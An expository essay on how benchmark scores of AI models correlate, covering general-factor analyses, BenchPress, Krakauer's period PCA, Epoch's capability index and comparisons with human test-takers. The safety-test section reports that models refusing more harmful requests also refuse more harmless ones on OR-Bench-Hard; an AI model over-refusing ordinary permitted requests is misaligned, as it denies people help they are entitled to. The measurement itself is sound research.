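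To decide how many dimensions to use, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of the known scores and predicted them with one dimension, then two, three and more. Using too few dimensions misses real differences between models, and using too many fits noise in the data. Two dimensions gave the lowest error. Because this result could have come from copying the scores of near-identical sister models, they also removed the newest 17 models together and predicted the rest of each one's scores from older models and two thirds of its own scores. Two dimensions still did best on the transformed scale, but one, two and three did about equally well on raw percentages.

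They also ran PCA on blocks of the matrix with no empty cells, where two components explained between 91% and 98% of the variance. These blocks are small, which weakens the evidence. The one with the most models (42) has only four benchmarks, and the one with the most benchmarks (13) has only six models. One component alone explained 78% to 90% of the variance, so even here the second adds only a modest amount.

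Zeng and Papailiopoulos's final predictor, BenchPress, had a median error of 4.6 points when they hid half of a model's scores, compared with about 10 for guessing each benchmark's average. BenchPress uses three numbers per model, the two coordinates and the model's average standing on its known benchmarks. On an updated matrix from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the error was 4.4 points, but they kept two dimensions without retesting whether that was best.

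The most quoted result is that scores on five benchmarks predict the rest of a model's scores with a median error of 3.93 points. The five are GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields), Codeforces (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and ARC-AGI-1 (abstract visual puzzles). The figure somewhat understates the error, because the median counts the five known scores as predictions with zero error and because Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five benchmarks that worked best on this same matrix.

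A stricter test imitates the release of a new model. For each of 27 models, BenchPress used only the scores of models released earlier, plus a few randomly chosen scores of the new one. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These medians again include the known scores as zero errors, which matters more here. If a model has 30 scores and ten are known, the median of all 30 errors is only about the 25th percentile of the errors on the 20 scores that were actually predicted.

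### What the two dimensions are, and when they fail

All 133 benchmarks load on the first dimension with the same sign and mostly similar strength, so this is the general factor again. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score highest on it, and tiny models with about a billion parameters score lowest. More than three quarters of the scores used to compute it are estimates, but 131 of the 133 benchmarks still correlate positively with it when only observed scores are used.

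The second dimension separates coding and long-document tests from competition mathematics and web search by agents. It doesn't rank models by strength, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet is near the top and the much stronger GPT-5.4 is near the bottom. Zeng and Papailiopoulos mention that it may partly reflect how much each developer trained its model on the kind of task a benchmark contains. In that case, it would reflect developers' priorities as much as a second ability.

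Predictions are worse for benchmarks on which models' scores vary widely, that few models have taken, or that don't closely resemble any other benchmark. They are also worse for weaker models, models without reasoning, and models unlike those already in the matrix. BenchPress predicted the newest third of the models better when it learned from the middle third than when it learned from the oldest. The error for the hardest model to predict is about forty times the error for the easiest.

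Topic seems to matter little when predicting a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed all other benchmarks in the same category, such as all other mathematics tests when predicting a mathematics test, they found no clear increase in error. Tests from other fields carried nearly the same information, as one would expect if a general factor explained most of the variation in scores.

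Scores on a few benchmarks are hard to predict from any other single benchmark. The median correlation between a benchmark and its best single predictor is 0.97, but for a collection of safety tests it is only 0.62. The next lowest correlation is 0.68, for MRCR, which requires a model to find particular passages in a very long conversation. On ComplexFuncBench, which tests complicated calls to outside software, predictions from the best single benchmark miss by a median of 11 points.

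Very high correlations should be treated as cautiously as low ones. GDPval, a test of professional work, correlates at 0.99 with WideSearch, a test of gathering information from the web, but only five models have taken both. All five are leading models, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that nearly any two benchmarks will correlate across so few leading models.

An error of 4 or 5 points is small when comparing a strong model with a weak one, but large when choosing between the best two. When two models' actual scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, BenchPress ranked them in the right order 92% of the time. Across all pairs that were not exactly tied, the figure was 84%.

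The number of dimensions that predicts best may also differ from the number that exists. A third ability that affected only a few sparsely reported benchmarks would be hard to estimate from this matrix, and including it could make predictions worse even if it were real. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) reports that it takes eight principal components to explain 90% of the variance in a table of 118 models and 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards, but only two for 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that a single component explains 95% of the variance for ten models on a still narrower set of tests, 23 cybersecurity tasks. More dimensions appear as the range of tests widens, though some of the eight may come from differences in how the nine leaderboards run their tests.

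### Whether the general factor has fallen

Krakauer studied 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Krakauer reports scores for 42% of the model-benchmark pairs, although the counts in the paper's appendix (246 of 546) make it 45%. Krakauer kept only the models with complete scores on a few tests, rather than estimating the missing scores. For 19 models and five tests, the first component explained 90% of the variance. The tests were MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programs).

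Krakauer then divided the timeline into four periods and ran a separate PCA for each, leaving out GPQA Diamond. The last two columns below are additions to Krakauer's results.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component | Second eigenvalue, as reported | Second eigenvalue, corrected | Average share from pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 | At least 63% |
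| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 | At least 36% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 | At least 38% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 | At least 50% |

In Krakauer's interpretation, the general factor was strongest while every company took the same approach of training larger models on more text. It weakened as companies specialised, most of all when reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 arrived.

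The fall to 64% is based on four models, too few for any conclusion. PCA uses each model's difference from the average score on each test. For any one test, these differences add up to zero, so three of them determine the fourth. Four models can therefore differ in at most three independent ways, however many tests they take, which leaves at most three eigenvalues above zero. These eigenvalues must still add up to 4, the number of tests.

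This makes the largest eigenvalue big even if the scores are pure noise. The squares of the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the squared entries in the correlation table, which are four 1s and twelve squared correlations. For *n* models with unrelated scores, a squared correlation averages 1/(*n* − 1), or one third for four models, so the squares add up to 4 + 12/3 = 8 on average. The eigenvalues themselves total 4, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 4 times the largest one, so the largest must average at least 2. Noise alone would therefore give the first component at least half of the variance on average, and 64% is not far above that. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis is impossible with four models and calls the result descriptive, but the paper's title and abstract give it much more weight.

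The reported eigenvalues for this period also look impossible. They should add up to 4, but the first, at 64% of that total, would be 2.56, and adding the reported second eigenvalue of 1.88 gives 4.44. The cause is almost certainly a harmless scaling error. Krakauer's formulas appear to divide by *n* when calculating the standard deviations used to standardise the scores, but by *n* − 1 when correlating them, which multiplies every eigenvalue by *n*/(*n* − 1). With four models, the total becomes 5.33, of which 64% is 3.41. Adding 1.88 leaves 0.04 for the third eigenvalue. Dividing all three by 4/3 gives 2.56, 1.41 and 0.03, which add up to 4. The same correction changes the second eigenvalues of the middle two periods to 0.24 and 0.42, the values Krakauer reports elsewhere in the paper.

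The slip doesn't change any of the percentages, because it multiplies every eigenvalue by the same factor. Correcting it does remove the sign of a second factor in the earliest period, where the eigenvalue drops from 1.24 to 0.83, below the Kaiser threshold of 1. The corrected value for the last period, 1.41, is still above 1, but this is weak evidence for a second factor because there are at most three nonzero eigenvalues and they must sum to 4.

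There is better evidence for a smaller fall. On all five tests, with seven models in each of the two middle periods, the first component's share of the variance dropped from 92% to 77%. Parallel analysis kept exactly one component in both periods, so the general factor was still present after the drop. Krakauer does not test whether the drop is larger than chance would produce, and with seven models per period, one or two unusual ones could account for it. The later period ended as the first reasoning models appeared, so if the drop was real, something other than reasoning models started it.

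Krakauer also arrived at 77% using a second method. Newer models are better at everything, which inflates the correlations when models of different ages are analyzed together. Krakauer therefore subtracted each benchmark's linear trend over time. Across all 19 models, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and every correlation stayed positive, with an average of 0.71. Krakauer treats the match as confirmation that the general factor has declined, but it may be a coincidence, because the 19 models include the seven from the peak period and one would therefore expect a value between 77% and 92%. There is stronger evidence that progress over time accounts for only a modest part of the positive manifold.

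Krakauer also argues that trade-offs lie beneath the general factor. After removing the first component from the five tests, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. However, arithmetic alone produces nearly this result. The five tests have almost equal loadings, so removing the component forces each model's five remainders to add up to about zero. If the remainders vary equally, their average correlation must be about −0.25. The average is therefore not evidence that being better at one skill makes a model worse at another. The positive correlations are more informative. MATH still correlates with GPQA Diamond (0.59), and GSM8K with HumanEval (0.53). This looks like a split between hard reasoning and routine step-by-step work, although GSM8K and HumanEval are also the two easier tests.

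### When tests become too easy

Even a large sample could show a false decline in the general factor if the tests no longer separated the models. Suppose two benchmarks measure the same ability, and each score contains its own random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the benchmarks will correlate at 15²/(15² + 2²), or 0.98. A few years later, all the models score between 90 and 97%, and the standard deviation of their true scores is 2 points. The correlation is now 2²/(2² + 2²), or 0.5, even though the benchmarks still measure the same ability.

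This is a serious problem for Krakauer's last period, because the best models had by then scored above 90% on several of the tests. Krakauer describes this saturation in detail but does not correct for it when comparing periods. Newer tests are also becoming saturated. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran or examined 54 benchmarks in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, and the best models exceed 90% on 13 of them.

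By contrast, BenchPress's matrix mixes models that could run on a phone with the largest in the world, which strengthens every correlation. Its evidence for a general factor is strong for that mixture. Neither study provides much evidence about how well one number would describe ten leading models released in the same month. It would probably describe them less well, if only because such models differ little in general ability.

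### Finer structure under the general factor

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, where others had found one or two. The factors, which they named with the help of language models, include long-document comprehension, knowledge of specialist fields, social and ethical judgement, precision, and graduate-level reasoning. Tasks that look alike sometimes fell under different factors. GPQA and TriviaQA are both question-answering tests, but GPQA fell under graduate-level reasoning and TriviaQA under finding evidence in documents. Two models with almost the same rating from human users, 1322 and 1316, had clearly different profiles.

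However, the number of factors, eight, depends heavily on the method. Maimon and colleagues kept factors with eigenvalues above 1 (the Kaiser criterion), up to 85% of the variance. With 44 unrelated tasks and 60 models, noise alone would give a largest eigenvalue of about (1 + √(44/60))², or 3.4, far above that threshold. They also used a rotation that keeps the factors uncorrelated, which spreads any general factor over all eight. Their profiles may describe models usefully, but they are not evidence against a general factor.

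To look for separate skills among agents, Shi and colleagues ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, including software engineering, web research and finance. They ran each model in two harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and feeds the results back to it), for 16 combinations. Most of the variation again lay along a single factor, and differences between harnesses added one more direction of variation. So the shift from answering questions to carrying out long tasks has not changed the general pattern, at least among these eight models.

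They then tested how many benchmarks one needs to run. They used a program to select benchmarks one at a time, favouring those whose ranking of the 16 combinations differed most from the rankings already covered. After 12 selections, each of the other 42 benchmarks had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the 12. This is a loose standard, because two rankings that correlate at 0.7 share only about half their variance. Some specialised benchmarks were hard to predict regardless of their difficulty, notably FinanceAgent, on financial research, and LabBench, on biology research. A company might want to buy an agent for tasks like these.

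The evidence is limited because half of the 16 combinations repeat a model already in the sample, so the effective sample is close to eight. Faulty tasks could also make a benchmark look more distinctive than it is. Shi and colleagues had people review the hardest tasks, and the reviewers rejected about a third as broken, for example because the automatic marking checked for details missing from the instructions.

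The finer structure also shows up in differences between companies. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared 34 models from ten companies on coding and science. The coding test was SWE-bench Verified, in which a model repairs real faults in existing software, and the science test was GPQA Diamond. Scores on the two tests correlated at 0.72 across all the models, and above 0.87 within each company that had at least four models.

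The correlation is lower across companies because each company emphasises different skills. Amin fitted a line across all the models to predict science scores from coding scores. Google's models scored on average 5.5 points higher in science than the line predicted, and Anthropic's scored 6.9 points lower. The research organisation Epoch AI also found a second component that distinguishes one company's models from the others. The emphasis also changes between releases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 13.1 points below the line, while Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month, was 3.5 points above it.

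Amin also reports that science scores rise at very different rates as coding improves, from 0.23 points per coding point at DeepSeek to 1.15 at Google, and interprets the rate as a measure of the quality of a company's training recipe. There are too few models to support that interpretation. Google's rate comes from five models, and it falls to about 0.57 without the oldest, Gemini 2.0 Flash. DeepSeek's comes from four, whose coding scores run from 16.8 to 74.4, a much wider range than Google's. The coding test is also becoming saturated, since the five best models were within 1.3 points of one another on it, compared with 9.1 points on the science test. The safer conclusion is that coding and science rise together at every company with enough models to check, while companies differ in which of the two is further ahead.

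### Safety tests do not share one factor

The benchmarks discussed so far mainly measure what a model can do. Tests of how safely a model behaves give a different picture. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Some contain harmful requests that a model ought to refuse. One, OR-Bench-Hard, contains harmless requests that look dangerous, as a question about killing a computer process might, and gives credit for answering them. Another is TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions from the Open LLM Leaderboard.

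They first used item response theory (IRT), a family of models that give the chance of success as a function of the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. In their version, the chance that a model gives the desired response to an item is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half of the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it succeeds 73% of the time when *a* is 1 and 95% of the time when *a* is 3. "Ability" here only means a tendency to do what the benchmark rewards, which may be nothing more than a habit of refusing.

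Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate ability for each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained only 47% of the variance and fitted very badly. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% and fitted well. Refusal strictness was practically unrelated to truthfulness, with a correlation of 0.01, but correlated with contextual harm at 0.65.

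There was no positive manifold. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two of the tests with harmful requests, correlated at 0.89 with each other but between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, which uses harmless requests. Models that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones. Reversing the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard would make these correlations positive, but truthfulness would still be unrelated to strictness, so one factor would not be enough.

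The evidence against a single factor is stronger than the evidence for exactly three. A second version of parallel analysis kept only two factors. The contextual harm factor may also partly reflect the scoring method, because it consists of the only two benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored by searching the answer for set phrases.

A model that could perfectly tell dangerous requests from harmless ones would do well on tests of both refusal and helpfulness, so the two scores need not be negatively correlated. The strong negative correlations among these 134 models suggest that they differ mainly in how cautious they are, and much less in how well they distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones.

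## Epoch's single index of capability and what it misses

If scores on different benchmarks mostly rise and fall together, they can be combined into one number per model. Epoch AI publishes the best-known number of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

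Epoch built the index because no single benchmark stays useful for long. According to Epoch AI's data, the first version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. GSM8K is therefore too easy to measure how much later models improved, and OTIS is too hard to distinguish GPT-4 from the models before it. But some models have useful scores on both an easier test and a harder one. GPT-4o mini scored 91% on GSM8K and 7% on OTIS, while o3-mini scored 77% on OTIS and 11% on the harder FrontierMath. These overlaps show how much harder one test is than another, so we can compare a model that took only the easiest test with one that took only the hardest.

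### One scale for models and benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It uses the same IRT formula as the safety study in the previous section, with a whole benchmark in place of a single question:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope, the counterpart of a question's discrimination.

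Suppose a model has a capability *C* of 150, and two invented benchmarks both have a slope *α* of 0.1. On the easy benchmark, with a difficulty *D* of 130, *α*(*C* − *D*) is 2 and the model's expected score is 88%. On the hard one, with a difficulty of 160, it is −1 and the expected score is 27%. GPT-5, which has an ECI of 150, got similar scores on real benchmarks, with 87% on OTIS and 25% on FrontierMath. Increasing the model's capability to 160 should raise its score by 7 percentage points on the easy benchmark, to 95%, and by 23 points on the hard one, to 50%.

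To illustrate the slope, Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, which asks for programs that solve unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, so a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues did this by minimising the squared errors. Epoch has since moved to a Bayesian method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that this method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

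Benchmark scores don't determine where the scale starts or how large a point is. Adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues set the scale by fixing one old benchmark, WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Epoch now fixes these two models at 130 and 150, which makes one of the old units worth about 24 points. GPT-4, which scored 1.60 on the old scale, is at about 125 on the new one. Because the zero is arbitrary, the ratio of 150 to 130 doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

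### How much one number leaves out

The fit in Ho and colleagues' paper explained 86% of the variation in scores, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. But some benchmarks are much harder than others for every model, so the difficulty values alone account for a lot of that variation. Within single benchmarks that had more than 25 scores, the fit explained 71% of the variation on average.

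Epoch AI warns that a specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very good at its speciality. Suppose a model takes four benchmarks, all with difficulty 140 and slope 0.1. It scores 88% on the coding benchmark, as a model with capability 160 would, and 12% on each of the other three, as a model with capability 120 would. Because the difficulties and slopes are equal, the capability with the smallest squared error is the one that predicts the model's average score, 31%. That capability is 132, which is too low for coding and too high for the other three benchmarks.

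The index penalizes a model less for tests it never took than for tests it did badly on, because the fit uses only the scores that exist. A model that can't process images at all may therefore score higher than one that processes them badly. The index also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its weight, and that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

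The prediction errors also differed by company. On SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests how well models work out where pictures were taken, Google's Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

### A second component that looks like Claude

Burnham (2025), in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, ran a principal component analysis (PCA) on the data behind the index to see whether such errors form a pattern. Burnham kept benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, then estimated each missing score from the five most similar models.

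The first component captured about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. The twelve largest weights, which make up 80% of the total, ranged only from 0.19 to 0.30, so no small group of tests dominates. Half is typical of human data but much less than the 90% Krakauer found with five tests. Burnham's benchmarks cover a much wider range, including video, office work and a factory-building game, which probably explains part of the difference.

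In a parallel analysis, the second component was on the borderline between signal and noise, and the rest looked like noise. These are the second component's largest weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office tasks in a simulated firm | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
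| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting how objects in a picture will move | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

Models that score high on this component are good at acting as agents, relative to their general level, and poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Burnham showed the weights to a colleague, who recognised the pattern as Claude's. The five highest models were all Anthropic's, including both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Burnham named the component "Claudiness". The five lowest were all OpenAI's, including GPT-5. Because the sign of a component is arbitrary, Burnham could equally have named it after OpenAI.

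Burnham's method of filling the gaps may have exaggerated the pattern. If a model's nearest neighbours tend to come from the same company, the method copies that company's strengths and weaknesses into the empty cells. Still, a difference between companies is consistent with both Ho and colleagues' errors and Amin's finding that Anthropic's models score lower in science than their coding scores predict.

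### Whether tests in the same field agree more

If skills were quite separate, two mathematics tests should rank models much more similarly than a mathematics test and a coding test do. Epoch AI later checked this by calculating rank correlations between 15 benchmarks, which it sorted into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". The typical correlation was 0.73.

Benchmarks in the same field agree more with each other than with benchmarks in other fields. The summary of Epoch's write-up gives a median of 0.79 within a field and 0.68 across fields, as does Epoch AI's newsletter. The write-up's description of the analysis reverses the two figures, almost certainly by mistake.

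Epoch calls the difference modest. Squaring the correlations makes it look somewhat larger, since rankings that correlate at 0.79 share about 62% of their variance and those that correlate at 0.68 share about 46%. The "other" category may also have lowered the correlation for tests in the same field, because its tests may have little in common.

Both figures are rough. Some pairs of benchmarks may have as few as five models in common, and two unrelated tests compared on only five models would often correlate at 0.5 or −0.5 by chance. Epoch also warns that mixing models of very different ages strengthens the correlations, as it did in Krakauer's data. A buyer choosing among this year's models should therefore expect correlations below 0.73.

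### How the ranking changes by field

Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the first two keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index but re-estimate each model's capability using only the benchmarks in one field. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well at mathematics as expected for a model with a general ECI of 160. The cybersecurity index adds 34 benchmarks because the general index contains almost none on cybersecurity.

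The leading model can change with the field. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compared the top models before Claude Fable 5.2 came out. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the general index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. GPT-6 Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

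A three-point lead is small, adding at most about 7 percentage points to the expected score on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1. The six-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's results in mathematics and software is more substantial. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models were gaining 0.55 of their units a year, or about 13 ECI points, so six points is five to six months of progress at that rate.

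The field indices can't show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software, because Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in every field. These two models probably have different strengths, since they are at opposite ends of Burnham's second component, but the scaling hides this and also distorts comparisons with other models. For example, if Claude 3.5 Sonnet would otherwise score 125 in mathematics and GPT-5 155, fixing them at 130 and 150 shrinks the gap from 30 points to 20, and a newer model that would have scored 170 scores 160 instead. A high mathematics ECI therefore means that a model is good at mathematics compared with these two.

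Splitting the index by field doesn't help with work that no benchmark covers. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### One deep ability or many paid-for skills

Burnham offers two explanations for why one dimension captures so much of the variation in models' scores. In the "deep" case, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves performance on all the tasks. In the "contingent" case, the skills are independent and each requires separate work. But customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all the skills at once and the scores still rise together.

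AI capabilities have looked separable at some times and general at others. AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict ordinary web text, yet they came to outperform specialised programs on one language task after another.

The deep and contingent cases can produce the same correlations. Suppose each of a model's scores is the sum of a part common to all tests, with a variance of 3 across models, and a part specific to that test, with a variance of 1. Any two tests then correlate at 3 / (3 + 1), or 0.75. In the deep case the common part is the underlying ability, while in the contingent case it might be the developer's budget, divided equally among the skills. A factor analysis of the scores gives the same results either way, including the loadings and the variance explained.

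If a developer spends money on coding alone, a model's mathematics should also improve in the deep case but not in the contingent one. Leaderboards seldom show this difference because companies usually work on many skills between releases, so training experiments provide better evidence.

Burnham counts the second component as slight evidence for the contingent case. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. I give this little weight even in Burnham's terms, because a general ability plus some specialised training would produce the same pattern.

 

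Burnham thinks developers' spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, though they might buy such data even if training on it improved other skills too. Another possible test is whether scores on a benchmark of something unusual follow the general dimension. But outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it.

The question was still open in August 2026, when Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) discussed it again. Models had improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch keeps secret and that developers are unlikely to have trained on. They also wrote software almost as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Both results suggest that some skills carry over to unfamiliar material, but the puzzles still require reasoning and the rare languages still require programming, and developers train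 both skills heavily. The results are weaker evidence about tasks where success is hard to check.

Whether the deep or the contingent case is true matters most for work that few customers pay for. In the deep case, a model that gets better at coding and mathematics should also get better at tasks such as cataloguing a museum's collection. In the contingent case, it may not get better at cataloguing until somebody pays for that training, and progress in general depends on developers continuing to spend.

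### Whether equal steps mean equal gains

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This would make it an interval scale, like Celsius, on which a degree is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) argues that neither the ECI nor any other current measure of AI capability is an interval scale.

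The spacing of ECI scores comes from the S-shaped curve that Epoch assumes, where going from 85% to 95% on a benchmark takes about three times as much extra capability as going from 50% to 60%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100%, which makes the two steps equal. The line explained 86.8% of the variation and the curve 86.4%, so the data give no good reason to prefer either spacing.

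Lewis accepts that this changes only the details. The ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models, so a different curve would not change the broad picture. The larger problem is that the method assumes every benchmark has a curve of the same basic shape, differing only in position and slope. Without that assumption, the scores determine little more than the order of the models.

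The Rasch model, a stricter version of IRT, gives every test the same slope. One extra unit of ability then multiplies the odds of success by the same amount on every test, which makes the scale an interval scale. The ECI lacks this property, since one more point raises the odds by about 8% on WeirdML and 23% on ARC-AGI. Lewis argues that even if Epoch found benchmarks with equal slopes, the result would measure how readily models answer benchmark questions, and equal steps in that need not be equal steps in capability.

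This affects claims about the speed of progress. Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. Lewis points out that many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time, with slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as those of older ones. If the newer tests favour what reasoning models are good at, the scale has shifted towards those skills, and part of the acceleration is an artefact. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because the newer tests may simply separate models better, which the slopes are meant to allow for. Another reason for caution is that when Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated histories with no acceleration, it detected one in 38% of them.

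The best reply to Lewis comes from a reader in the comments on the essay, who argues that temperature had the same problem. Thermometers that work on different physical principles can disagree everywhere except at the points where their makers calibrate them to agree. Scientists and engineers still make good use of such measures by checking whether they predict something of practical interest.

The ECI does fairly well by that standard. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of this time, compared with 75% for scores on GPQA Diamond alone. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five ECI points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so equal gains in points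 added more hours at higher scores. At that rate, if a model scoring 130 had a one-hour horizon, a model scoring 140 would have a four-hour horizon and a model scoring 150 a sixteen-hour horizon.

The reply justifies using the index to predict particular results, but it doesn't show that equal gains on the index are equally impressive. Claude Fable 5.2 is eight points above GPT-6 Astra. On a benchmark with difficulty 170 and slope 0.1, it should therefore score 60% to GPT-6 Astra's 40%. Whether those eight points are a bigger advance than the previous eight depends on what one wants the model to do.

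## People and AI systems on the same tests

Every score behind Epoch's index comes from an AI model, so the index doesn't show where people would fall on its scale, or whether a chemist would rank above or below a model at 150. People are hard to place because they and models find different things difficult. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* gathers published human results for many of the tests in the index. Three volunteers made no mistakes on VPCT, which tests predictions of how objects in a picture will move. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, people with or working towards doctorates in other fields scored 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Many models scored well on science questions but poorly on puzzles.

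### Why one number cannot rank both

This example compares one person and one model on two tests. The person's scores are real averages, though they come from two different groups of graduates. The model's scores are invented.

| Test-taker | Abstract puzzles | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 98% | 22% |
| Model | 20% | 80% |

In Epoch's formula, a higher capability means a higher expected score on every benchmark. The person scored higher on the puzzles and the model scored higher on the science questions, so no choice of difficulties or slopes can fit all four scores. If the fit ranks the person higher, it can match both puzzle scores, but the best it can do for science is a nearly flat curve that predicts about 51% for both the person and the model, which is wrong by 29 points each time. Ranking the model higher would be worse, with errors of 39 points on the puzzles.

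The lab ran into this problem when it added groups of people to Ho and colleagues' data as if they were models. With all 38 benchmarks included, average people came out as more capable than specialists. Missing scores probably caused most of that error. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which the method rates as difficult because models used to do badly on them, while specialists had mostly taken hard science tests. When the lab assumed that specialists would score 100% wherever average people scored above 90%, most of the specialist groups ranked above average people. Filling in missing scores doesn't fix the comparison between people and models, because the tests' order of difficulty really does differ between the two.

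The lab first tried to solve the problem by removing eight benchmarks that people find easy. On the remaining tests, which were mostly technical and scientific, the groups ranked as expected, with average people scoring 0.55, educated non-specialists 1.54 and specialists 2.54. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 2.54, so models had reached the specialists' level by 2025, but on a scale that excludes the tests people do best on.

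### Four abilities instead of one

In September 2026 the lab published a version that keeps all the benchmarks and gives each test-taker four abilities. The technique is multidimensional item response theory, which extends the usual formula to several abilities at once:

expected score = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−(*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ + *a*₃θ₃ + *a*₄θ₄ − *b*)))

The four θs are the test-taker's abilities. Each benchmark has four positive loadings *a*, which set how much each ability counts; a difficulty *b*; and a guessing floor *c*, which is 0.25 when each question has four options.

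This formula can reproduce the crossed orderings. Suppose the puzzles depend only on the first ability and the science questions only on the second, and every item has a loading of 1 on its ability and a difficulty of 0. Suppose also that guessing scores 25% on the science questions and 0% on the puzzles. A person with abilities of 3 and −3 should then score 95% on the puzzles and 29% on the science questions. A model with abilities of −1 and 2 should score 27% on the puzzles and 91% on the science questions.

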